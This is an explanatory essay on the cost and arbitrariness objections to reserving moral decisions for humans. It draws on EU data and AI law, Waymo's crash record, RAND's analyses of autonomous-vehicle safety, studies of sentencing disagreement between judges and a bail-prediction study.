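# Cost and arbitrariness objections to reserving moral decisions for humans

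## What does it mean to reserve a moral decision for humans, and why do critics object?

Under many laws, professional codes and ordinary moral views, a human must make certain decisions, such as whether to jail someone, which patient to treat first, or whether to fire a weapon. For most of history nobody needed to say this, because only humans could make these decisions. Software now recommends or makes some of them, and in some cases it may do better than people. Some lawyers, philosophers and legislators think a human should still decide. Their critics reply that this leads to avoidable deaths and less fair decisions, and that nobody has a principled way to say which decisions to reserve for humans.

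In a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a person accused of a crime goes home or waits in jail for trial. In an invented example, a county's judges decide 10,000 such cases a year, and in 8 percent of them they jail someone who would have returned to court and harmed nobody. A program reading the same files would make that mistake in 5 percent of cases, without increasing the number of dangerous people released. But the county allows only judges to order detention, even if a machine would decide better, so it wrongly jails 300 more people a year than it would with the program.

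Courts have come fairly close to such a rule. In *Robophobia*, the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods describes *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. But the court held that due process forbids judges to treat the score as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community.

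A moral decision is a choice that puts someone's life, liberty, health or fair share at stake and that facts alone do not settle, because the chooser must also weigh one claim or value against another. These claims or values can concern just one person. In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2024) gives the example of choosing a treatment for a single patient, where accepting more pain may improve the chance of survival. A reserved decision is one that a law, rule or moral view says a human must make, even if a machine would make it better. A delegable decision is one that people may leave to a machine if the machine makes it well enough. A hospital that keeps a doctor on a task only because the software is still poor has not reserved the decision, since it would use the software if it were good enough.

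### Four strengths of reservation

The strictest form is an absolute ban, under which no machine may make the decision, however good its record. Woods counts thirty countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that want such a ban for autonomous weapons, which would select and engage targets without human intervention. A human veto, known as a human in the loop, is less strict. The machine recommends or acts, and a person must approve the result or can override it. A right to ask for a human is less strict still, because the machine decides by default and the affected person may opt out. The White House proposed this in 2022 in its "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", though only "where appropriate". The last form is a presumption in favour of humans, who decide until someone shows that a machine does it better.

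The number of extra detentions depends on the kind of reservation. A ban guarantees all 300. Under a veto, the number depends on what judges do with the program's advice, and under a right to ask, it depends on how many defendants ask. A presumption allows the extra detentions only until the evidence comes in. It barely fits the definition, because it lapses just when the "even if" would start to apply. Most critics could accept a presumption, but they would argue about how much proof should be needed to end it and who bears the harm in the meantime.

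European law mixes these strengths. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The DPO Centre's *Article 22* lists three exceptions, which apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person keeps at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome, according to the text reproduced by the Dresden data-protection firm DATUREX.

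It is debatable whether this is a ban or a right. Ireland's Data Protection Commission presents it to the public as a right in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. The lawyer Thomas Helbing reads it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*. On either reading, none of the three exceptions depends on accuracy. Even if an agency's program were demonstrably fairer than its staff, Article 22 would still apply to it unless a legislature passed a law authorizing its use.

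The European Commission has proposed changing the article. In March 2026 the digital-rights network EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has a position too, so the 2016 wording stands for now. The United Kingdom has replaced that wording with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. Mishcon de Reya's *Automated processing and significant decisions* explains that British law treats a decision as "solely" automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. An official's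 signature on whatever the screen shows would presumably not count as meaningful involvement.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to a veto. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The Commission's summary adds that those people must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system. This duty covers design and supervision, and does not require a human to make each decision. It does not yet apply, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, citing late technical standards among other reasons. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. High-risk systems already on the market by then are exempt unless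 their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Defenders of such rules appeal mainly to dignity, answerability and legitimacy. They argue that a person should not become the mere object of a machine's output, that someone who can give reasons and take blame should stand behind the decision, and that power over citizens is rightful only when other people exercise it. Two defenders, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, whom Woods quotes as opponents, hold that humans should judge because only humans can be defendants. They accept that keeping a human in the loop may well make decisions less accurate and less consistent.

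### The cost objection

The cost objection goes after that price. Its premises run as follows.

1. By a fair measure, the machine makes fewer harmful errors than the humans who now decide.
2. The rule keeps the machine from deciding, so the extra human errors happen.
3. What people gain from having a human decide is worth less than avoiding those errors.
4. Nobody should keep a rule that costs more than it is worth.
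5. So nobody should keep this rule.

A formula gives the size of the loss:

yearly cost = number of decisions × (human error rate − machine error rate) × harm per error

For the county, if a wrongful detention lasts 30 days, that is 10,000 × (0.08 − 0.05) × 30, or 9,000 days of wrongful jail a year. The benefit side is the number of decisions times the value of having a human make each one. The number of decisions appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves a break-even condition for a single case:

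value of a human deciding ≥ (human error rate − machine error rate) × harm per error

Here the right-hand side is 0.03 × 30 = 0.9 days, so reserving the decision is justified only if having a judge decide is worth at least 0.9 days in jail per defendant. That doesn't sound absurd. One defendant might accept a 3-percentage-point higher chance of a wrongful month in jail to have a person hear the case, while another might think the trade insane. Far fewer people would accept the trade if the gap were 20 points or the error were a death.

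The formula makes two simplifications. It counts only one kind of error, but a bail court can also err by releasing someone dangerous, and each kind needs its own term. It also assigns the same harm to every error. Practical Ethics' *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?*, a post on an Oxford blog, assumes that the machine is far more accurate but raises the concern that its rare failures may be stranger and worse than human ones. For example, two simple pricing algorithms once bid each other up until a book about flies was priced at $23 million, a mistake that even a tired bookseller would not have made. When harms differ, the comparison becomes human error rate × harm per human error against machine error rate × harm per machine error. In the county, the judges' errors cause 0.08 × 30 = 2.4 days of harm per case. If the program's average mistake causes 48 days of harm, its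 total is also 2.4 days per case, and it loses its advantage even though it still makes fewer mistakes.

Someone who thinks that machine judgment wrongs the defendant in itself, much as punishment without a trial would, can also reject the calculation altogether. They deny premise 4, and no error rate will change their mind until they say whether anything could outweigh that wrong.

### The arbitrariness objection

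The other objection needs no error rates.

1. Defenders reserve some decisions for humans and leave others to machines.
2. Such a line needs a relevant difference between the two sides, and its defenders must apply that difference consistently.
3. Each difference they offer also holds of decisions they leave to machines, or fails to hold of decisions they reserve.
4. What really explains the line is habit, or a bias towards humans.
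5. So the line has no justification.

The objection depends mainly on premise 3, which critics must defend by answering each proposed difference in turn. If a defender says that judges should decide bail because the state owes a person reasons, critics can reply that human judges regularly issue summary orders with no explanation, as Woods points out, and that officials deny visas without giving their reasoning. If the proposed difference is that life is at stake, critics can reply that software already matches kidney donors with patients.

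Either objection can succeed without the other. Suppose defenders hold that only a person may order another person's confinement, and they apply this principle without exception to courts, asylums and quarantine. The arbitrariness objection fails, but the cost objection still holds if the county wrongly jails 300 more people a year than it would using the program. Now suppose the program's errors are exactly as frequent and harmful as the judges'. The cost objection fails, but a county that insisted on a judge for bail while letting software allocate its hospital beds would still have to explain why it treats the two decisions differently.

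The cost and arbitrariness objections also call for different remedies. If a rule costs too much, the remedy is to let the machine decide. If a line is arbitrary, the remedy could be to delegate more decisions or to reserve more, and the objection alone gives no reason to prefer either. An arbitrary line can also be acceptable. A voting age of eighteen is arbitrary to the month, but most people are content with it because some line has to exist and this one does little harm. Defenders of reserved decisions could make the same argument only if the cost of reserving them were low, so critics usually press both objections together.

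### The critics and what they claim

Woods gives the broadest statement of the case. He defines robophobia as "a bias against robots, algorithms, and other nonhuman deciders", and finds it on roads and in hospitals, courts and armies. He objects to it because people die or go to jail when other people prefer a worse decider, and he leaves open whether robots deserve fair treatment for their own sake. He thinks an algorithm should be judged by whether it outperforms the current method, so flaws alone are no reason to reject it. But "bias" is a strong word to apply to all his examples. People who demand more of a machine than of a judge may have a reason, since Woods himself says that a bad algorithm repeated over millions of decisions does more damage than a single bad official.

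Cary Coglianese, who teaches law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that government owes people a good decision, whoever or whatever makes it. His essay *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, discusses the legal scholar Aziz Huq's analysis of a right to a human decision. If machines do better on the dimensions that matter, Coglianese sees at least a prima facie case against a right to a worse decision from a human. He expects that people may one day claim a right to a machine's decision, and he points to eBay, where customers who have used the fully automated dispute tool are more inclined to return than customers who never had a dispute. This is thin support, because much less is at stake in a refund than in a decision to jail someone. He also concedes that machines may do worse on fundamental value choices. That is a large concession, since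 a defender of human decisions will reply that jailing people before trial involves exactly such a choice.

Conitzer asks only why anyone automates moral decisions, and he declines to argue that the benefits outweigh the risks. His seven reasons are speed, scale, complex optimisation, better models of consequences, transparency of process, human weakness under conditions such as fatigue or drink, and saving money. Several of these fit the cost formula poorly. A self-driving car facing an imminent accident must brake or swerve before its passenger understands what is happening, so there is hardly a human decision to compare with the car's. In a kidney exchange, the number of possible sets of matches grows exponentially. A committee could choose from a shortlist, but the program that drew it up would already have traded some patients' claims against others'. Transparency also conflicts with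 the human veto, because a published policy loses much of its purpose if officials can overrule it case by case. Conitzer suggests letting only a supermajority of human judges do so.

Conitzer imagines a government health line that uses AI only because it is cheaper, even though callers would be better off with a well-trained person. The error gap is negative in this case, so by its own reasoning the cost objection favours using the person, unless the savings do more good elsewhere.

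### Supposing the machine is better, and showing it

Much of this literature begins by supposing that machines decide at least as well as humans. The Practical Ethics post imagines an AI that does so 99.99 percent of the time in some limited situation. It also quotes Rosa Brooks, a law professor and former Pentagon official, who asked whether people could ethically refuse to let machines make life-and-death decisions if the machines would make them better. This supposition is a fair way to distinguish people who believe in reserving decisions for humans from people who only doubt the technology, since only the first group would still want a human to decide after granting it. But granting it provides no information about any actual court or hospital.

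In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl championed statistical prediction over clinicians' intuition, and large meta-analyses across many fields have since supported him. Woods cites this record as evidence that algorithms outperform people at discrete tasks, and a forecast is a discrete task. A bail decision includes a forecast of whether the defendant will come back to court, but it also requires a judgment about how much risk justifies locking up someone who hasn't been convicted. A program can outperform people at the forecast without having been tested on that judgment.

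## What does it cost to keep humans driving when a safer machine exists?

Driving is the easiest place to test the cost objection. Almost everyone agrees that a crash is an error, whereas people often disagree about whether a bail decision was one. One company's driverless cars have also now covered enough miles for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, which is 55 fewer crashes. For crashes with any reported injury, the reduction is 82 percent, or 841 fewer crashes. Waymo counts every crash its cars were in,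 whoever was at fault.

Dividing each reduction by its percentage gives the expected number of crashes. A reduction of 55 serious crashes, or 94.8%, means about 58 were expected and about 3 happened. A reduction of 841 crashes with any injury, or 82.1%, means about 1,024 were expected and about 183 happened.

| Kind of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
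| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Luck could have produced a count as small as three, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. If the 58 is right, the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent.

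### Where the 58 comes from

The company estimates the expected number from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars mostly use, which leaves out freeways. It then weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes than quiet ones. The resulting human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

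Waymo also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury to account for those not reported to police, which federal researchers estimate are 32 percent of injury crashes. If it does this by dividing by 0.68, removing the correction would lower the expected number of crashes from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction from 82 to 74 percent. The serious-injury figure has no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

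The benchmark counts vehicles in crashes, and the average American crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the number of human crashes per mile would therefore make humans look almost twice as safe as they are. Counting vehicles also makes it wrong to scale the saving up to a whole city, because a collision between two human-driven cars is counted twice.

Some differences remain, since Waymo has no mileage data by time of day and its cities get little snow. Quartz, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that analysts also point to the cars' restriction to pre-mapped urban roads, and that critics want more independent evaluation. Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, and anyone can download the data and rerun the comparison. This would make it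 hard for Waymo to hide a bad crash, but the company still chose the benchmark. Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan, a transport researcher at the University of Michigan, who praises the care taken to make the comparison fair, though hers is an outside expert's opinion in a company announcement rather than an independent study.

Insurance claims offer a partly separate check and come closer to measuring fault. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, which Waymo cites, found that Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer property-damage claims than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no injury claims. A later study covered 25 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when the comparison was limited to human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so modern brakes and sensors explain little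 of the gap. But three of the first study's six authors also co-wrote papers behind Waymo's crash benchmarks.

If the figures are roughly right, the error gap in the cost formula is about 0.2 serious crashes per million miles. Human drivers would then be in one more serious crash than the machine every five million miles, so keeping a human at the wheel on these streets is worthwhile only if that much human driving is worth the extra crash. Someone who drives 10,000 city miles a year for fifty years covers a tenth of that distance.

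### Too few deaths to compare

None of these numbers is for deaths alone. The company says it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference in fatal crashes, so it groups them with serious-injury crashes.

In 2016 two researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, worked out how many miles would be enough. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the human record for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For a fleet that has killed nobody, they used this formula:

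miles needed = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here C is the confidence required and R is the chance of driving one mile without a death. With C at 95 percent and R at 0.9999999891, the fleet must drive 275 million miles. Waymo's total falls just short of that. The formula also assumes no deaths, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Meeting the requirement would show only that the fleet's death rate is no higher than the human one.

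Showing an improvement takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars' true death rate were 20 percent below the human rate, a fleet would need to drive about 5 billion miles to show the difference with 95 percent confidence, and more than 11 billion to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 518 years to cover the longer distance.

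The mileage needed falls quickly as the safety gap widens, though. If driverless cars cut deaths by 80 percent, about as much as Waymo reports for injuries, an exact version of the same test would need roughly 600 million miles. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in June, its fleet would cover that in just under three years. (The 600 million figure uses the national death rate, which includes freeways and motorcycles, so a city benchmark would change it.) The mileage is a lasting obstacle mainly for a machine that is only slightly safer than people, and in that case keeping humans driving also does less harm.

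*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on an engineers' mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car's mileage as the only thing known about it. Nobody builds such a car without first doing extensive safety work, and the miles add to any confidence gained from that work. Waymo's own reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, are one example of this other evidence. In simulation, its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had caused them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

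### Would people still have the right to drive?

Sparrow and Howard (2017) conclude in *When human beings are like drunk robots* that human driving should become illegal once machines are safer drivers. They argue that people may risk their own lives but have a much weaker right to impose risks on others without their consent. The public tolerates ordinary driving because transport seems to require it, and resents drunk driving because it adds danger for no good reason. Once a car can make the same trip more safely by itself, a sober driver also adds danger for no good reason. By the same reasoning, they hold that selling driverless cars is unethical for as long as the cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

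They admit that the law already tolerates more risk than transport requires, since lower speed limits would save lives. This is a serious problem for them, because if a society may accept extra deaths so that people arrive sooner, it is not obvious why it may not accept some so that people can drive themselves. They answer a similar objection, about devices that limit a car's speed, by predicting that the public will see a speed limiter as a restriction and a driverless car as an improvement. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why one risk is permissible and the other is not.

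The argument also depends on which human driver the machine must outperform. A small group of young or reckless drivers causes most road deaths, so a self-driving car could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. Sparrow and Howard think a consequentialist, who judges a policy by its total results, would introduce the cars as soon as they were safer than the average driver. A Kantian, who refuses to trade one person's safety for another's, might wait until they were safer than most drivers or even the best one. Sparrow and Howard side with the consequentialist on public health, and they expect engineers to close the gap between these standards quickly anyway.

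Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk ones, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 percent and fatigue in 2.5 percent. As a crude estimate, if the same shares held for the 58 expected serious crashes and none of them overlapped, removing the crashes involving these factors would leave about 27. Waymo's three crashes would still be 89 percent fewer than that. The estimate makes sober drivers look safer than they are, because it removes the drunk drivers' crashes but keeps their miles. An exceptionally careful driver might still do better than it suggests.

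A ban on human driving would make sense only where people have a safer way to travel, and robotaxis serve few places. Sparrow and Howard don't expect governments to outlaw all human driving at once. They think it more plausible that the law will require new cars to drive themselves, with no manual option, or forbid people to take over a self-driving car on public roads.

### Waiting for a better machine, or not waiting

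In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Kalra and fellow RAND researcher David Groves modelled what happens if regulators hold out for near-perfect cars. In one scenario, cars 10 percent safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90 percent safer by 2035 and account for 80 percent of American miles after forty years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other scenario, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are almost perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, but the cars have saved only 580,000 lives by 2070. The researchers ran 500 scenarios, and waiting did not save more lives over the long term in any of them.

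The model assumes that cars learn faster when more people use them, which favours an early start. The history since 2017 gives some reason to doubt how much this matters. Waymo reports its 95 percent reduction after driving less than 0.01 percent of the nearly 3 trillion miles Americans drive in a year. Its cars drove those miles on mapped streets without snow, so the result may not carry over to every road. But if cars can become that good before they are common, waiting for good ones does less harm than the model suggests. A regulator who demanded a 90 percent reduction in serious crashes would also, on the company's figures, already have to allow these cars on these streets.

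RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of a company developing autonomous vehicles, and says that he had no influence on the work. Kalra does not recommend releasing autonomous vehicles as soon as they show any advantage over human drivers. She thinks a public backlash after a single crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths, so the right time to release them is probably when they are somewhere between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect.

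Woods would go further than RAND's early scenario. He says a case could be made for allowing cars that are 20 percent worse than human drivers, if there were good reason to expect them to become several times better once many people used them. In a hypothetical city, human drivers kill 100 people a year. A driverless fleet would kill 120 a year for two years and 50 a year after that. Over ten years, the fleet would kill 640 people and human drivers 1,000, so switching to the fleet would save 360 lives.

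But during the first two years the fleet kills 40 more people than human drivers would have. Passengers may have accepted this risk when they got in, but pedestrians did not, and a pedestrian killed by a worse car in year one gets no benefit from safer cars in year five. Sparrow and Howard's principle would rule out the fleet for this reason, even though they want human driving banned later.

Woods has two possible replies. First, nobody knows in advance who will die, so anyone who lives in the city for the whole ten years faces a lower total risk with the fleet than without it. This works for most residents, but someone who is ninety, or who moves away after a year, bears the early risk and misses most of the gain. Second, every country already lets learner drivers onto the road, although they are worse than average and the pedestrians around them have not consented. This is a problem for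 anyone who treats consent as decisive. But a learner has to practise in traffic, usually with someone experienced in the next seat, whereas a company can do much of its learning in simulation or with a trained driver ready to take over. If it can reach human-level safety that way, accepting the 40 deaths only gets it there sooner.

The argument also depends heavily on a forecast of improvement. Woods himself asks how soon the improvement must come, and he requires a high level of confidence that it will. A regulator would have to accept harm that is certain now based on a prediction, usually from the company that wants to sell the cars. The argument is therefore much weaker than the case for allowing a car that already has a better record.

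### A human in the cab

Some unions and legislators still want the law to require a human aboard. In March 2026, members of the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, rallied in Denver for House Bill 26-1286. According to Teamsters Local 455's *Colorado Teamsters Demand Statewide Referendum on Driverless Trucks* (2026), the bill would let Coloradans vote on whether commercial driverless vehicles over 26,000 pounds must have a human operator. The year before, the governor had vetoed a bill requiring human operators.

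The union gives three reasons. It says that driverless trucks would be disastrous for public safety in the Rockies, which are already hard to drive in, and that they threaten the livelihoods of thousands of drivers. It also wants voters to make the decision because it believes technology companies otherwise would.

Waymo's figures come from passenger cars on city streets and leave out freeways, so they do not refute the safety reason. But anyone who supports the requirement only on safety grounds would have to drop it once the trucks had a good enough record. It is also unclear how much safer the operator would make the trucks. Sparrow and Howard point out that people supervising a reliable machine soon stop paying attention, and may need from 2 to more than 30 seconds to understand what is happening when it hands back control.

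The concern about jobs would remain no matter how safe the machines were. Losing a livelihood is a real harm and should be weighed, but it doesn't show that a human ought to make the driving decisions. A state could also protect drivers' incomes through compensation or retraining while keeping whatever safety the machines offer.

The same concern is more prominent in the dispute over robotaxis in Washington, D.C., where the crash data are more relevant. A bill there would allow fully driverless taxis, and Teamsters Local 639's *DC Teamsters, Labor Coalition Demand City Council Reject Anti-Worker Waymo Bill* (2026) objects mainly that it fails to protect workers. The union adds that bills to legalise driverless vehicles have failed this year in every state that considered them. If Waymo's safety record carried over to Washington, protecting taxi drivers' jobs by keeping driverless taxis out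 would mean more injured pedestrians, and the union would have to justify accepting those injuries.

### Is driving a moral decision at all?

Someone who wants to reserve moral decisions for humans can accept all the crash statistics and still argue that they are irrelevant because driving is a skill. Keeping a car in its lane doesn't require weighing one person's claim against another's. Letting software do it would be like letting a calculator do long division, and would have no bearing on who should send people to jail.

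Woods distinguishes preferences that mostly burden the person who holds them from those that burden the public. A patient who insists on a less accurate human surgeon mainly endangers himself, while a person who insists on driving endangers everyone nearby. Drivers also decide who bears that danger. For example, a driver behind a cyclist can wait or squeeze past, which saves a few seconds but makes the cyclist less safe. Facts about braking distances can't determine how much delay the cyclist's safety is worth, so this is a moral decision even if most drivers make it without thinking.

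People still have to make moral choices when software drives the car. As Woods notes, a car that never exceeded five miles an hour would be very safe, but nobody would use it. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk to accept for the sake of speed, and whose safety comes first. Woods cites surveys in which people want driverless cars to reduce total casualties, but would rather ride in one that puts its own passengers first. Millions of drivers now settle such questions separately and mostly by habit, whereas a company's engineers would settle them in advance for every car running the same program.

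The defender could respond by splitting the task, so that legislators decide how much risk the cars may impose and on whom, and the machine drives within those limits. This would keep the moral decision with humans and still avoid most of the crashes. But a legislature could do the same with bail. It could decide how much risk justifies detention and let a program apply that threshold to each defendant. Anyone who accepts the split for driving would have to explain why a judge must still decide each bail case.

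## What do inconsistent judges cost, and could an algorithm do better?

Judges who read the same case file often disagree about what should happen to the defendant. Critics of reserving these decisions for humans object that two people who did the same thing can get very different punishments depending on which judge hears their case. A single program applied to both would at least treat them alike.

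Disagreement between judges is hard to measure in real courts, because a judge who seems harsh may have had worse defendants. In 1974 the federal judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, avoided this problem by running an experiment. Fifty of them sentenced up to thirty defendants each from identical files. Twenty of the files were real probation reports with the names and dates changed, and the organisers had asked for cases that no judge would find unusual. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) ranked the sentences in each case from lightest to heaviest. These are the prison terms, in years, for four of the more serious cases.

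| Case | Lightest | Sixth lightest | Median | Sixth heaviest | Heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Bank robbery | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| Selling narcotics | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Theft from interstate commerce | Probation | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7.5 |

In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the person should go to prison. They still disagreed in 12 after Partridge and Eldridge set aside the five lightest and five heaviest sentences. Parole could not narrow the gap between prison and probation, but it would have narrowed some of the gaps between prison terms. In the extortion case, for example, the minimum time before parole ranged from one year to six years and eight months.

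The sentences were hypothetical, so the judges may have taken less care than usual. Partridge and Eldridge thought this might exaggerate the disagreement, though probably not by much, since experienced judges sentencing familiar kinds of crime disagreed about as much as the others. They worried less that the judges never met the defendants, because a good impression in person would probably have lowered most judges' sentences together.

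Almost all the judges were harsh in some cases and lenient in others, so removing the harshest few would have changed little. A judge's average sentence therefore hides most of the disagreement. For this reason, Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, who studied the federal sentencing guidelines, call the differences between judges' caseloads the "tip of the iceberg".

### Why the judges disagree

In late 1979 interviewers presented sixteen invented cases to federal judges across the country. Each case was a card listing seven facts, such as the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age and record, and the money involved. The average prison term was seven years. *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) reports that two judges picked at random differed by 3.5 years. According to a University of Chicago podcast with Sunstein, the judges all agreed on prison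 in only three of the sixteen cases.

Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, who ran the survey, used 208 judges' answers in *Sentence Decisionmaking* (1981) to work out where the variation in prison terms came from. The facts on the cards explained 45 percent of it. Another 21 percent came from some judges being generally more severe than others, and about 23 percent from judges reacting differently to the same fact, especially whether the crime was robbery or fraud. Together, these differences between judges explained about 44 percent of the variation, nearly as much as the facts of the case.

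A real case file contains far more than seven facts, and Clancy and colleagues treat their figures as indicators of disagreement rather than measurements of it. *Noise in judicial decision‐making* (2026) criticises this line of research for relying on short, low-stakes vignettes and on small, mixed groups of judges. It instead uses an exam for early-career judges in Poland, which included a 390-minute exercise. The University of Cambridge, where one author is a doctoral student, said in its announcement that the research suggests punishment is closer to roulette than to genuine justice. TRAC, a research centre that collects American court records, also found large differences between judges in the same courthouse when it examined more than 370,000 federal cases from 2007 to 2011.

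Some of this disagreement is about what prison is for. Clancy and colleagues asked judges what they hoped to achieve with particular sentences, and a majority named the same goal in only three of the sixteen cases. Judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets tended to give the longest terms, and those who wanted to rehabilitate him tended to give the shortest. A defender of human judges could say that this is healthy, because a society that disagrees about punishment ought to have judges who disagree too, but each defendant is still sentenced according to his own judge's view rather than a blend of all the judges' views.

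### Is a consistent machine a more accurate one?

Kahneman and his co-authors call this unwanted variation noise, and they distinguish it from bias, which is the error that judges share on average. In an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman gives the equation that connects the two:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

If b is the judges' average error and d is the difference between one judge's error and that average, that judge's squared error is (b + d)², or b² + 2bd + d². Across all the judges, d averages zero, so the middle term also averages zero. The average squared error is therefore b² plus the average of d², and the average of d² is noise squared.

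Suppose the right sentence for some crime is five years, but half the judges give seven and the other half give three. They are right on average, but each is off by two years, so their mean squared error (bias squared plus noise squared) is 0² + 2² = 4. A machine that gives everyone six years has a bias of one year and no noise, so its error is 1 and it is more accurate than the judges. A machine that gives everyone eight years is just as consistent, but its error is 9, much worse than the judges'. Consistency improves accuracy only if the shared error is small enough, here less than two years.

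The judges in the 1979 survey would be fairly easy to beat on this measure. If their sentences followed a bell curve, an average gap of 3.5 years between two judges would imply noise of about 3.1 years. A perfectly consistent machine could then be wrong by three years on every sentence and still do slightly better than judges who were right on average.

But squared error is only one way to add up mistakes, and it gives large ones extra weight. Take 1,000 defendants in the five-year example. The judges give 500 of them two years too many, which adds up to 1,000 years of undeserved prison. The machine that is one year too harsh gives all 1,000 one year too many, which adds up to the same total. Someone who cares mainly about undeserved imprisonment would see no gain from the machine, even though its squared error is a quarter of the judges'. The machine does spread the harm evenly, and a court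 that discovered the error could correct it by taking a year off every sentence, whereas no single adjustment would correct the judges' sentences.

The court could discover the error, though, only if it knew that the right sentence was five years. Researchers can measure noise without knowing the right sentence, because they only need to measure how much the judges' sentences differ. They can't measure bias that way, and no experiment that gave judges identical files has shown what sentence a defendant deserved. A critic can therefore show that a sentencing program would remove the noise, but needs an independent standard of the right sentence to show that the total error would fall.

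Other ways to reduce noise leave the decision with a person. A law Congress passed in 1984 led to mandatory guidelines that confined each federal sentence to a narrow range. In 2005 the guidelines became advisory. Kahneman told Nesterak that the noise then returned to roughly its earlier level, and that the judges were happier. He thinks a simple rule can replace human judgment in some tasks but not in sentencing, where he would rather have judges work through a case in a disciplined way before forming an overall impression. So anyone making the cost objection has to compare the machine with judges who follow guidelines as well as with judges left to themselves. Mandatory guidelines can force a judge to ignore something that sets a defendant apart, but a program that applied the same ranges would have the same drawback.

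### A program for bail

Bail is an easier test than sentencing because part of the decision can be checked. In New York City, judges decide whether to detain people based on a prediction of whether they would fail to appear in court, as Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. If a judge releases someone, the court finds out whether the prediction was right.

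*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges with a program, using the city's records from 2008 to 2013. The program was a set of decision trees, an older technique than today's language models. It was trained on the records of released defendants to predict who would fail to appear. It used only information that the judge also had at the hearing, such as the current charge and the criminal record, and it did not use the defendant's race.

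The researchers then simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk, starting with the lowest, until the share released matched the judges' share. The crime rate fell by up to 24.7 percent. Alternatively, up to 41.9 percent fewer people could have been jailed with no change in the crime rate. In the main results, "crime" means failing to appear in court, though the researchers report that other kinds of misconduct, including violent crime, fell too.

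Much of the gain came from the defendants the program ranked riskiest to release. Judges released almost half of the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. The program released a safer defendant for each extra one it jailed, so the gain did not come from jailing more people overall.

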